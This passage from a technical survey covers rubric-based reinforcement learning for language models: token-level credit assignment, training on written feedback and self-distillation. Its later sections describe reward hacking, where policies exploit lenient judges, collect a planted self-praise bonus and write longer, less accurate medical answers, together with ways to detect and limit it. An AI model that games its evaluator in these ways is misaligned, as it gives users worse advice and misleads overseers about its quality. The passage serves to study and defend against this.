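Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, avoid that problem by using the policy itself to find the relevant tokens. They first split a rollout's advantage into a signed credit for each criterion:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{s_j}{S}\,\big(z_{ij} - \bar z_j\big)$$

Here $s_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, $S$ is the sum of the positive point values in the rubric, $z_{ij}$ is 1 if rollout $i$ meets the criterion and 0 otherwise, and $\bar z_j$ is the share of rollouts in the group that meet it. The credits add up exactly to the rollout's advantage $A_i$ because this version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

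In the original medical example, half of the group is correct and half is concise, so A gets +0.125 for correctness and −0.125 for concision, which sum to zero. In the variation where only D gives urgent-care advice, D gets about +0.19 for that advice and −0.125 each for being wrong and being long-winded.

Proposition 1 in the paper describes what ordinary GRPO loses by using only the total credit for an answer. Every pattern of credits with the same total produces the same update, and credits that cancel out produce no update. Because the total is spread evenly across tokens, a token that deserves reinforcement is pushed in the wrong direction when the answer's total is negative. Measured against an ideal allocation, the loss for each criterion equals the variance of the ideal credit across tokens, so the loss is zero only if every criterion applies equally to every token.

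The proposition doesn't say how to find the ideal allocation, and CoCA estimates it in three steps:

1. Add one criterion to the prompt and have the policy recompute its predictions for each token of the answer it has already written.
2. Measure how much the predictions at each position changed, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
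3. Give more of that criterion's credit to positions where the predictions changed more.

The weight of token $t$ for criterion $j$ is

$$\omega_{ij,t} = \frac{T_i\, e^{\beta d_{ij,t}}}{\sum_u e^{\beta d_{ij,u}}}$$

where $d_{ij,t}$ is the divergence, $T_i$ is the number of tokens, and $\beta$ sets how concentrated the credit is. The weights average 1, so a criterion's total influence stays the same. They are also always positive, so only the judge's verdict determines whether the credit reinforces or suppresses. A token's final advantage is the sum over criteria of credit times weight.

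Suppose that the first half of A gives the correct diagnosis and the second half repeats it. If the weights for correctness are 1.6 in the first half and 0.4 in the second, and those for concision are the reverse, then each token receives

$$\begin{aligned} \text{first half:}\quad & 0.125 \times 1.6 - 0.125 \times 0.4 = +0.15\\ \text{second half:}\quad & 0.125 \times 0.4 - 0.125 \times 1.6 = -0.15 \end{aligned}$$

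The average is still zero, but the update now reinforces the diagnosis and suppresses the repetition.

To save compute, CoCA does this only for the two criteria with the largest credits in each rollout and spreads the remaining credit evenly. It can't help with inactive criteria, whose credit is zero for every rollout.

### What CoCA gained

Zhu and colleagues trained separate policies for medicine and science from Qwen3-8B, using Gunjal and colleagues' datasets, and averaged the results over seven benchmarks. The table compares ways of distributing credit.

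| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Same advantage for every token | 60.3% |
| Total advantage, with one set of token weights for all criteria | 61.7% |
| CoCA | 64.5% |
| CoCA, with the weights moved to random tokens | 53.1% |

CoCA gained 4.2 points over standard rubric training, with a larger gain in medicine (about 5.5 points) than in science (2.5). Moving the weights to random tokens kept the same set of advantages but left the policy worse than before training. This is strong evidence that it matters which tokens get the credit, and it suggests that a bad method of locating them can do more harm than using none.

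A comparison of individual criteria before and after training shows that CoCA both fixed more failures and caused fewer new ones:

| | Standard training, medicine | CoCA, medicine | Standard training, science | CoCA, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmet criteria that the policy learned to meet | 36.7% | 46.3% | 26.5% | 32.0% |
| Met criteria that it stopped meeting | 10.8% | 8.6% | 9.5% | 7.6% |

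Conflicting credits were common. In roughly half of the rollouts, at least one criterion's credit had the opposite sign to the total advantage.

The same language model judged answers in training and evaluation, which could inflate the gain. With a different judge, CoCA led standard training by 3.4 points. CoCA also improved results on two multiple-choice exams with known answers, by 3.8 points on MedQA and 2.8 on GPQA-Diamond. Its lead varied considerably with other starting models, from 4.1 points for Qwen3-4B to 1.3 for Olmo3-7B. The extra passes through the policy slow each step, but in medicine CoCA beat standard training's best validation score in about a third of the time.

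CoCA locates relevant text only roughly. The researchers had GPT-6 Astra mark the words related to a criterion in 1,000 cases and checked a fifth of the markings by hand. The average divergence was higher on the marked words in 98.8% of cases, but at least twice as high in only 47.0% of medical cases and 61.6% of scientific ones. Much of the credit therefore reaches unrelated text. An omission is even harder to locate because the answer has no passage about the missing topic. The credit then goes to places where the criterion would have changed what the policy wrote next.

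### Protecting good passages in low-scoring answers

CoCA redistributes credit in every answer, whereas Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CriPO*, intervene only where they find what they call a *suppressed criterion*. A criterion is suppressed when at least one rollout meets it but the advantages of the rollouts that meet it add up to less than zero, or to exactly zero if no more than half of the group meets it. Urgent-care advice is suppressed when D alone gives it. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, more than 25% of prompts had at least one suppressed criterion throughout training.

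To find the relevant tokens, CriPO prompts a copy of the policy with the finished answer and an instruction to change or delete whatever satisfies the suppressed criterion. It then selects the tokens in the original answer to which this copy gives a probability below 10%. CriPO sets the advantage of these tokens to zero if another rollout with a positive advantage meets the criterion, and to +0.1 otherwise. In the example, D's urgent-care advice would get +0.1 while the rest of D kept its −0.58.

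Of 8,497 tokens that this procedure selected, 44.3% were punctuation, line breaks and other formatting, and only 21.5% carried subject matter, such as "liver" or "therapy". Formatting can mark where a useful passage begins or ends, but a procedure that selects twice as much formatting as content could be improved.

CriPO also addresses criteria that no rollout meets. It takes the best rollout, gives a copy of the policy this rollout and the unmet criteria, and trains the policy towards the copy's predictions at the positions where the two models' predictions differ most. Qwen3-4B averaged 72.4% over five medical and scientific benchmarks with the full method and 69.1% with GRPO. For Qwen3-1.7B, the scores were 64.1% and 61.2%. Training took about 7% longer.

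Protecting suppressed criteria probably accounts for only part of that gain. On test questions, adding the protection lowered the share of prompts with a suppressed criterion from 25.1% to 22.7% in medicine and from 5.6% to 5.1% in science. It also made medical answers noticeably longer. Xia and colleagues attribute the extra length to richer content, but their scores come from rubrics that mostly reward coverage. Given the results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, longer medical answers with higher rubric scores need a separate check that the important advice is still easy to find.

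### Credit up to the supporting sentence

A judge can also point to the relevant passage directly. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, train a model that answers questions about images, such as charts and diagrams. Their judge returns a verdict on each criterion and, where possible, the sentence that supports it. The criterion's credit then applies to every token from the start of the answer to the end of that sentence:

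$$A_t = \alpha\, z(R_{\text{ans}}) + (1-\alpha)\sum_j \rho_j\, z(s_j)\,\mathbb{1}[t \le t_j]$$

Here $R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, $s_j$ is the verdict on criterion $j$, $\rho_j$ is that criterion's share of the total weight, and $t_j$ is the last token of the supporting sentence. The function $z$ standardises each score within the group, as GDPO does. If the judge finds no clear supporting sentence, the credit covers the whole answer.

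The method sensibly stops at the sentence, because later text can't have contributed to it. Crediting earlier text can also make sense, since a correct reading of a chart may depend on earlier steps, but the method also credits earlier text that had nothing to do with the sentence. If D's urgent-care advice came last, the positive credit for it would also go to all of D's errors.

The researchers started from Qwen3-VL-8B and trained on about 50,000 examples. On general and academic questions, rewarding only the final answer gave an average score of 66.25. Adding the summed rubric score raised this to 67.74, and using separate credits with the sentence cut-off raised it to 68.04. Most of the gain came from having a rubric. The last 0.30 points also include the effect of standardising each criterion separately, so the experiment gives almost no evidence that the cut-off helps. Tian and colleagues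 note that their judge never receives the image and relies on the criterion's wording for what the image shows.

### Training on the feedback text

These methods still start from numerical scores. A written comment can also describe how to fix an answer, but a reward model trained on written reasons passes none of that description on to the policy.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, propose a *feedback-conditional policy*. They put the comment before the prompt and train the model to produce the answer that received it. After training, a user puts the desired comment there, such as "correct and concise". With enough data, the model would give answer $y$ with probability

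$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)$$

where $c$ is the comment and $p(c \mid x,y)$ is the chance that the answer would receive it. Suppose that the starting model writes a correct but long answer 50% of the time, a short but wrong one 30% of the time, and a correct short one 20% of the time. If these receive the comment "correct and concise" with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the products are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.16. Asking for that comment would raise the share of correct short answers from 20% to 67%.

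In a second stage, the model writes answers with a positive comment in its prompt, receives new comments on them, and trains on those. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and 38.7% after the second. GRPO reached 38.4%, so text feedback matched scalar rewards here but didn't clearly beat them. GPT-5-nano wrote all the comments. Despite the title, the researchers still used scores to choose which comments counted as positive.

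The policy responded to the comments. On one mathematics test, it scored 68.5% with a positive comment in the prompt and 17.1% with a negative one. But comments about length made the second stage unstable, because asking for concise answers produced shorter ones, which earned more praise for concision. The answers kept shrinking until the researchers removed such comments. A developer who wants concise medical advice would face the same problem.

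### The model as its own teacher

In *self-distillation*, a model with the feedback in its prompt acts as a teacher for the same model without it. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, first let the policy write an answer, then have the teacher recompute the probability of each token. The advantage of a token is

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

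where $f$ is the feedback and $y_{<t}$ the answer so far. If the feedback raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, its advantage is +1.10. If the feedback lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1, the advantage is −1.61. The full method does this for the likeliest alternatives at each position as well as for the token that the policy chose, so it can indicate what should have come instead.

The method was tested on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The feedback was an error message or a failed test, plus a correct attempt from the same group if there was one. Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% accuracy with this method and 41.2% with GRPO, and the method needed only a quarter as many generated answers to match GRPO's final score. Averaging each answer's token advantages into a single number removed some of the gain but still beat GRPO, so both the content of the feedback and applying it to specific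 tokens helped.

The results depend heavily on what the teacher is shown and how it is updated. By step 60, showing the teacher only error messages gave 39.9%, showing it only correct attempts gave 42.6%, and showing it both gave 48.3%. Adding the policy's original attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered this to 44.5%, apparently because the teacher stayed too close to that attempt. Letting the teacher change freely with the policy eventually made training diverge, so the researchers kept it close to an earlier version. The method also needs a capable model. It barely improved on GRPO with Qwen3-0.6B and did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

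In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the policy write a second attempt after reading a critique, then train it to produce that attempt without the critique. They weight each second attempt by its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts, so training makes a failed second attempt less likely, even if the policy had given it a high probability. Subtracting the average reward of the second attempts, as GRPO would, gives them all a weight of zero when they all succeed, so the policy learns nothing from them.

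Llama-3.1-8B reached 80.2% accuracy on a logic puzzle about truth-tellers and liars, compared with 37.3% with GRPO. The gain was much smaller on MATH500, at 54.8% against 52.6%. On a creative-writing test, the score rose from 6.83 to 8.80 out of 10. Replacing the critiques with a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect gave worse results on the puzzle and on mathematics, so the policy used the content of the critiques. A 235-billion-parameter model wrote the critiques, so some of the benefit may come from knowledge that the smaller model lacked.

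Song and colleagues also trained the policy to predict the critique of its own answer, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. This scored even higher on the puzzle (88.0%) and MATH500 (56.7%), but slightly lower on creative writing (8.40). Ordinary GRPO on two-turn conversations with critiques scored 35.2% on the puzzle and 52.3% on MATH500 on first attempts, no better than GRPO without critiques.

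### When self-distillation makes the policy worse

Self-distillation has done badly when the feedback is a rubric. Zhu and colleagues gave the teacher the full list of criteria and trained Qwen3-8B to match the teacher's predictions, without rewards. The average score fell from 55.3% to 50.4%. Training on ordinary rubric rewards alone gave 60.3%, and adding a small amount of self-distillation lowered this to 56.7%.

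| Study | Model and task | Extra information for the teacher | Before training | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hübotter and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, programming | Errors, failed tests, correct attempts | 27.9% | 41.2% | 48.8% |
| Song and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, logic puzzle | Critique of the first attempt | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, medicine and science | The rubric | 55.3% | 60.3% | 50.4% |
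| Xia and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, medicine and science | The rubric | 64.2% | 69.1% | 60.1% |

The two studies with rubrics share three authors and much of their data, so they do not independently confirm each other. Their results also conflict in places. On test questions from the training datasets, self-distillation slightly improved Qwen3-4B but made Qwen3-8B worse.

The difference in feedback is a likely reason for the contrast. An error message describes what went wrong in a particular attempt, and a correct attempt has already passed the tests. A rubric lists what a good answer needs, but not which criteria this answer has failed, so the teacher may penalize passages that were already fine. In CoCA's analysis of individual criteria and tokens, self-distillation and the judge's verdict pushed in opposite directions about 49% of the time, which is little better than chance.

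Proposition 2 in *CoCA* shows that matching a better teacher can lower the reward even when the teacher really is better. Suppose that the policy must choose one of three next tokens:

| Token | Reward | Policy's probability | Teacher's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 45% | 5% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 65% |

The teacher's average reward is 0.325 and the policy's is 0.275. For a small training step of size $\eta$, the change in the policy's reward is approximately

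$$\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim p}\!\left(R(a),\ \log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}\right)$$

where $p$ is the policy's distribution, $q$ the teacher's and $R(a)$ the reward for token $a$. The covariance here is −0.19. The teacher rates token 2 far lower than the policy does, so the step mostly moves probability away from it. Much of that probability goes to token 3, which is already common and earns nothing. With $\eta = 0.1$, the average reward falls from 0.275 to 0.257.

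The example is correct, but it covers only small steps. If the policy kept moving towards the same teacher, its reward would fall to about 0.23, then recover and end at 0.325. In self-distillation the teacher is a version of the policy and can change during training, so the policy may never complete that path. Zhu and colleagues reasonably call the proposition a plausible explanation for their result rather than a proof that self-distillation must fail.

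The result also depends on which way round training measures the difference between policy and teacher. CoCA's experiment minimised $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, which averages over the policy's own choices. One reply is to minimise $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$ instead, which averages over the teacher's. This amounts to a distributional form of DAgger, an older imitation-learning method in which the learner acts and an expert shows what it would have done in each situation. In the distributional form, the expert supplies a probability for every option. Repeating the derivation of Proposition 2 with the divergence reversed gives a change of approximately

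$$\eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{q}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[R]\big)$$

which is positive whenever the teacher has the higher average reward. In the example, moving a tenth of the way from the policy's probabilities to the teacher's raises the reward from 0.275 to 0.280.

CriPO uses this direction of divergence to teach unmet criteria and improves on GRPO. But it also keeps the ordinary rewards and trains only on the best rollout, so the improvement can't be credited to the divergence alone.

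Reversing the divergence doesn't make a poor teacher safe to copy. The guarantee concerns a single token choice, and requires the teacher to choose better than the policy at that point in an answer the policy began and will finish. A teacher that writes excellent answers from scratch may still choose poor tokens halfway through a flawed one. Developers can test this before training by having the teacher add the next sentence to the policy's unfinished answers and the policy write the rest. A judge then compares the results with what the policy writes unaided.

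## Testing what the trained policy learned

The reward almost always rises during reinforcement learning because the algorithm optimizes it. A rising reward shows that the policy has found answers that score well, but not that it has learned what the evaluators wanted. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) therefore treats a rubric's own score as uninformative about quality. For a system that searches documents before answering, it reports scores from two other judges that never received the rubric. One judge's average score rose from 0.637 to 0.648 when the rubric reward was added to training. The gain is small, but the training judge's quirks are unlikely to explain it.

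Probes and rationale consistency can't settle the question either, since both examine the reward model and not the policy.

A policy can improve on the training objective mostly by changing its style. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) used comparisons labelled with ArmoRM to train a small add-on that could only strengthen or weaken a language model's internal features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They then switched off the add-on's changes to one kind of feature at a time. In a 2-billion-parameter model, switching off changes to style features, such as formatting and punctuation, raised the training loss from 2.58 to 5.12. Switching off changes to features for honesty, safety and ethics raised it only to 2.63. The gap was smaller in a 9-billion-parameter model, where the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style changes and to 2.67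 without the honesty, safety and ethics changes. The add-on also badly damaged both models' writing, so the experiment is better evidence of what the objective rewards than of what ordinary training teaches.

### Checking the judge with a panel

The most detailed study of this problem is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which Scale AI published in May 2026. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, once for each combination of subject (medicine or science) and training judge (the weaker GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the policy's answers to 300 test questions. The panel used the same rubrics and weighted sum as the training judge, so any gap between their rewards comes from differences in their verdicts.

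The *exploitation rate* is the share of newly earned credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in R_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in C_t} w_c}$$

Here $C_t$ is the set of criteria, across all the test questions, that the training judge credits at checkpoint $t$ but did not credit at the previous one. $R_t$ contains those that all three panel members reject, and $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$. Suppose that the training judge newly credits four criteria for a medical answer:

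| Newly credited criterion | Weight | Panel members who accept it |
|---|---|---|
| States the main recommendation | 4 | 3 |
| Says when to seek urgent care | 3 | 0 |
| Names two warning signs | 2 | 1 |
| Advises rest | 1 | 0 |

The panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 4 of the 10 points, so the exploitation rate is 40%. Requiring unanimity makes the measure conservative, since a majority vote would also reject the warning signs criterion and give a rate of 60%.

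| Run | Judge's agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge's rate in medicine rose by about 25 points with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters too, so a larger policy doesn't avoid the problem.

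Training with the weak judge helped at first. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising. HealthBench scores rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. The paper says this decline erased a quarter of the gain, but its figures work out to 19%. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316 on HealthBench.

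The exploitation rate is an imperfect measure of harm because the share of bad credits can rise late in training even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge any more than before. By then, few real improvements are left to make, but answers still vary between checkpoints and the judge's errors keep producing new credits. The fall in the panel's reward and in the HealthBench score is more convincing evidence of harm.

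The panel also consists of models. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel members and the training judges with medical and scientific experts on about 6,400 verdicts, using an F1 score averaged over passes and fails. Panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3, the strong training judge about 80, and the weak judge 74.5 to 76.3. The strong judge matched experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the 15–21% may be the panel's mistakes rather than the judge's. The answers they judged came from older GPT-4 models, and the figures could differ for answers from a policy trained to score well with a judge.

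In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with five different judges, and the resulting scores varied substantially. Training on a plain average of the judges' scores worked no better than training with the best single judge.

### How judges give false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge newly credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. Language models described each error and sorted the descriptions into three kinds:

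| Error | Share | Example for a medical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a dose and a duration, and the answer gives only the dose |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The answer lists serious symptoms but never says to seek urgent care |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The answer discusses the right drug but makes a different claim about it |

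The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. In 32.9% of all the cases, a criterion joined two requirements and the answer met only one. Splitting such criteria before training takes little effort and looks worthwhile, although the study didn't test it.

A developer can also test for false credit by deleting the relevant text. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit and used GPT-5.5 to remove whatever the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 removed only generic statements and kept the required content, they gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. A perfect judge would score 0% on the first test and 100% on the second. Some of the original credits were probably wrong, so those answers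 had no relevant text to delete. That would inflate the first pair of figures, but crediting those answers is still an error by the judge.

These comparisons don't show whether a judge's bias *causes* a policy to get worse. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a known bias to a judge, such as a 0.5 bonus for any answer that praised itself. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to collect the bonus, and its score excluding the bonus stalled or fell. Ordinary training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

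In the other two settings the policy never exploited the bonus, probably because the rewarded behaviour was too rare for training to find. The policy tended to find a bonus sooner if the rewarded feature already correlated with good answers early in training, which is the kind of feature developers are least likely to suspect.

### A check that needs no second judge

Regrading every checkpoint with three large models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. It measures how far the policy, without the rubric, behaves as it would with the rubric in its prompt:

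1. Put the rubric in the prompt and sample ten answers to each test question.
2. Compute the average log-probability per token of each answer, once with the rubric in the prompt ($\ell^{\text{cond}}$) and once without it ($\ell^{\text{prompt}}$).
3. Average the difference over all answers:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\big[\ell^{\text{prompt}} - \ell^{\text{cond}}\big]$$

The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. Since $e^{-0.3} \approx 0.74$, the policy gives a typical token about 74% as much probability without the rubric as with it.

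Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Two quantities that both rise over training can easily correlate this strongly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. With the weak judge, the gap came closest to zero in mid-training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of training, so it gave no reason to stop earlier.

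A policy still has much to internalise. In medicine, the untrained model earned a panel reward of 0.75 with the rubric in its prompt, about twice the best reward that training with the weak judge achieved without the rubric in the prompt.

But the gap is a reliable measure of improvement only if the rubric describes a good answer. If the rubric is incomplete, moving closer to it may make answers worse even as the gap improves.

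### When the rubric is incomplete

That seems to have happened with the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final medical policy with the base model on 500 prompts. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of them. The same three models without the rubric preferred the base model on 78.4%. Ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Base model | Trained policy | Change |
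|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A better judge reduced the drop in quality but did not prevent it. GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 points with the strong one.

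The researchers suspect an imbalance in the rubrics. They sorted 12,956 criteria by whether each asks for some content or asks the answer to avoid a fault:

| Type of criterion | Share of the weight | Met before training | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for content | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Asks for the absence of a fault | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The remaining 1.1% fitted neither type. Rubric writers can easily list facts an answer should contain, but they can't foresee every way it might be wrong, bloated or irrelevant. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, which are easy to append to any medical answer. The policy met these criteria 25.6% of the time before training and 60.4% after.

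Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. When the policy met more of the content criteria for a given prompt, its answer also tended to be longer and to contain more incorrect claims. The *share* of claims that were incorrect hardly changed with the number of criteria met, which suggests that the extra errors came mainly from making more claims.

How bad this is depends on the judge and the questions. The "rubric-free" judges still had instructions to attend especially to factual correctness, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Those instructions are sensible for medicine, but they favour the base model. On HealthBench prompts, the same judges rated the trained policy only 0.24 points lower overall and preferred the base model on about 57% of prompts without a tie. More worryingly, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that on science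 questions GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90.3% of pairs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1.2%. A single rubric-free judge is therefore not a safe replacement for a single rubric-based one.

### Is the imbalance the cause?

Mahmoud and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the imbalance caused the decline. Their evidence is correlational, and they ran each setting once. Changing the balance and retraining would be a stronger test.

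Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, come close to doing this. They split each answer into units of about a sentence and compute its precision, the share of units that are both factually correct and needed for some criterion. The reward combines precision with the usual rubric score, here called recall. With equal emphasis on the two,

$$R = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

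An answer with ten sentences, six of them correct and needed, has a precision of 0.6. If its recall is 0.9, the reward is 0.72. Adding ten pointless sentences leaves the recall at 0.9 but halves the precision, and the reward falls to 0.45.

A policy trained on the rubric score alone beat the base model in 10.6% of medical comparisons. A policy trained on the combined reward won 68.0%, and it met a similar share of the rubric criteria in much shorter answers. On HealthBench, the win rate rose from 22.1% to 74.1%. This is good evidence that a reward with no penalty for bad content causes much of the decline. However, the main comparison used Scale AI's rubric-free judge prompt, which covers much the same qualities as the new reward. Ryu and colleagues report that their policy also stayed ahead of the base model under other prompts.

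Missing penalties can't be the whole explanation, because *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* recovered part of the loss by regrouping the same criteria, which is the idea behind ProRubric. A decline isn't inevitable either. *ResidencyRL* (2026) trained a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash in simulated clinical encounters. Clinicians then compared 97 cases without knowing which model was which, and they preferred the trained version. Human evaluators who had no part in the training are more persuasive here than another panel of models would be.

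### Rubric Dropout

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by removing a random share $f$ of the criteria from the reward at each training step, keeping at least three. All rollouts for a prompt lose the same criteria so that their rewards are comparable.

Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a rollout's advantage is its lead over the group, $u = \sum_k w_k \delta_k$, where $\delta_k$ is its verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average. If dropout removes each criterion independently,

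$$\mathbb{E}[u] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \operatorname{Var}[u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Suppose two rollouts each lead by 1, the first on a single criterion and the second by 0.25 on each of four. When dropout removes half the criteria, both lead by 0.5 on average, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Dropout therefore makes the reward less reliable for a trick that satisfies one criterion, but also for a rollout whose only advantage is saying when to seek urgent care. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting from dropout any criteria that must always count, but they haven't tested this. They offer the variance argument only as an intuition.

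They graded answers to new questions every 20 steps with the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They tracked four measures:

- the stronger judge's score
- the gap between the two judges' scores
- *overclaim*, the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects
- the full-rubric reward on the training questions, to check that dropout wasn't just slowing training down

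The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter model. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Training | Best score, stronger judge | Late score, stronger judge | Late overclaim | Late training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, no dropout | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% | 98.0 |
| Medicine, 30% dropout | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9% | 97.8 |
| Medicine, 50% dropout | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% | 97.6 |
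| Science, no dropout | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% | 94.8 |
| Science, 30% dropout | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8% | 96.3 |
| Science, 50% dropout | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% | 95.7 |

Dropout hardly changed the best score but slowed the later decline, and training reward stayed almost as high. In science, the benefit was about seven points. Removing 60% of the criteria, which the researchers tried only in medicine, did slightly worse than removing none. Tyagi and colleagues' method of shifting weight toward criteria the policy can still learn from also did worse here than making no change, with a late score of 27.0.

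The medical gains are too small to rely on. Nearly every figure comes from one run, and the researchers repeated 50% dropout only for the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine. Its late score was 26.2 in the first run and 23.1 in the second, compared with 23.2 without dropout, so the gain disappeared. The science results are more promising because the late score improved at all three model sizes and both dropout rates.

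Stopping early looks better than dropout if a developer can run the stronger judge at all. In science, the best checkpoint without dropout scored 67.5, ten points more than the late average with 50% dropout. Picking the best of many checkpoints inflates that score a little, but not by ten points. Dropout is more useful as an easy precaution when nobody can check often.

Both of these judges apply rubrics, so the four measures mainly detect errors in verdicts. A policy could score well on all four and still write answers that people find bloated.

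### An audit from start to finish

An audit should establish whether the policy changed in the ways the evaluators wanted and, if not, which step in training went wrong.

1. Before training, write down each attribute's intended weight and any limit, such as how much concision the developer will give up. Add attributes that the reward leaves out, since a problem like the sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o update can otherwise go unmeasured.
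2. Choose prompts that training didn't use, and generate answers from the starting model and the trained policy with the same settings.
3. Hide which model wrote each answer and use evaluators that had no part in training. People should rate at least a sample, and judges from other model families can rate the rest. Each evaluator should rate only one attribute, to limit halo effects.
4. Compute the change in each attribute with its margin of error, and the change that the training reward model reports for the same answers.

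The changes in the attributes needn't be proportional to their weights, because some attributes are easier to improve than others. The weights set the relative value of a point on each attribute, so if correctness has a weight of 0.4 and concision 0.2, one point of correctness is worth two of concision. The sum of the measured changes, each multiplied by its weight, shows whether the policy improved by the developer's own standard.

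In this invented example, a developer trains a medical chatbot with a reward model that learned from annotators' ratings and has one output per attribute. The audit uses 400 prompts, and the figures are percentages of answers with each quality.

| Attribute | Intended weight | Change according to the reward model | Independent evaluators, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.4 | +15 | 70 → 72 | +2 |
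| Says when to seek urgent care | 0.3 | +40 | 40 → 60 | +20 |
| Concise | 0.2 | −28 | 75 → 45 | −30 |
| Asks about other medicines | 0.1 | 0 | 2 → 2 | 0 |
| Free of irrelevant advice | not in the reward | – | 82 → 61 | −21 |

The reward model reports a weighted gain of

$$0.4 \times 15 + 0.3 \times 40 + 0.2 \times (-28) + 0.1 \times 0 = 12.4$$

but the evaluators' ratings give

$$0.4 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 20 + 0.2 \times (-30) + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.8$$

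Almost none of the apparent improvement remains. With 400 prompts, the margin of error on the change in correctness is about 6 points, so correctness may not have improved at all.

To find the cause of each problem, the developer checks one step at a time against something more trustworthy.

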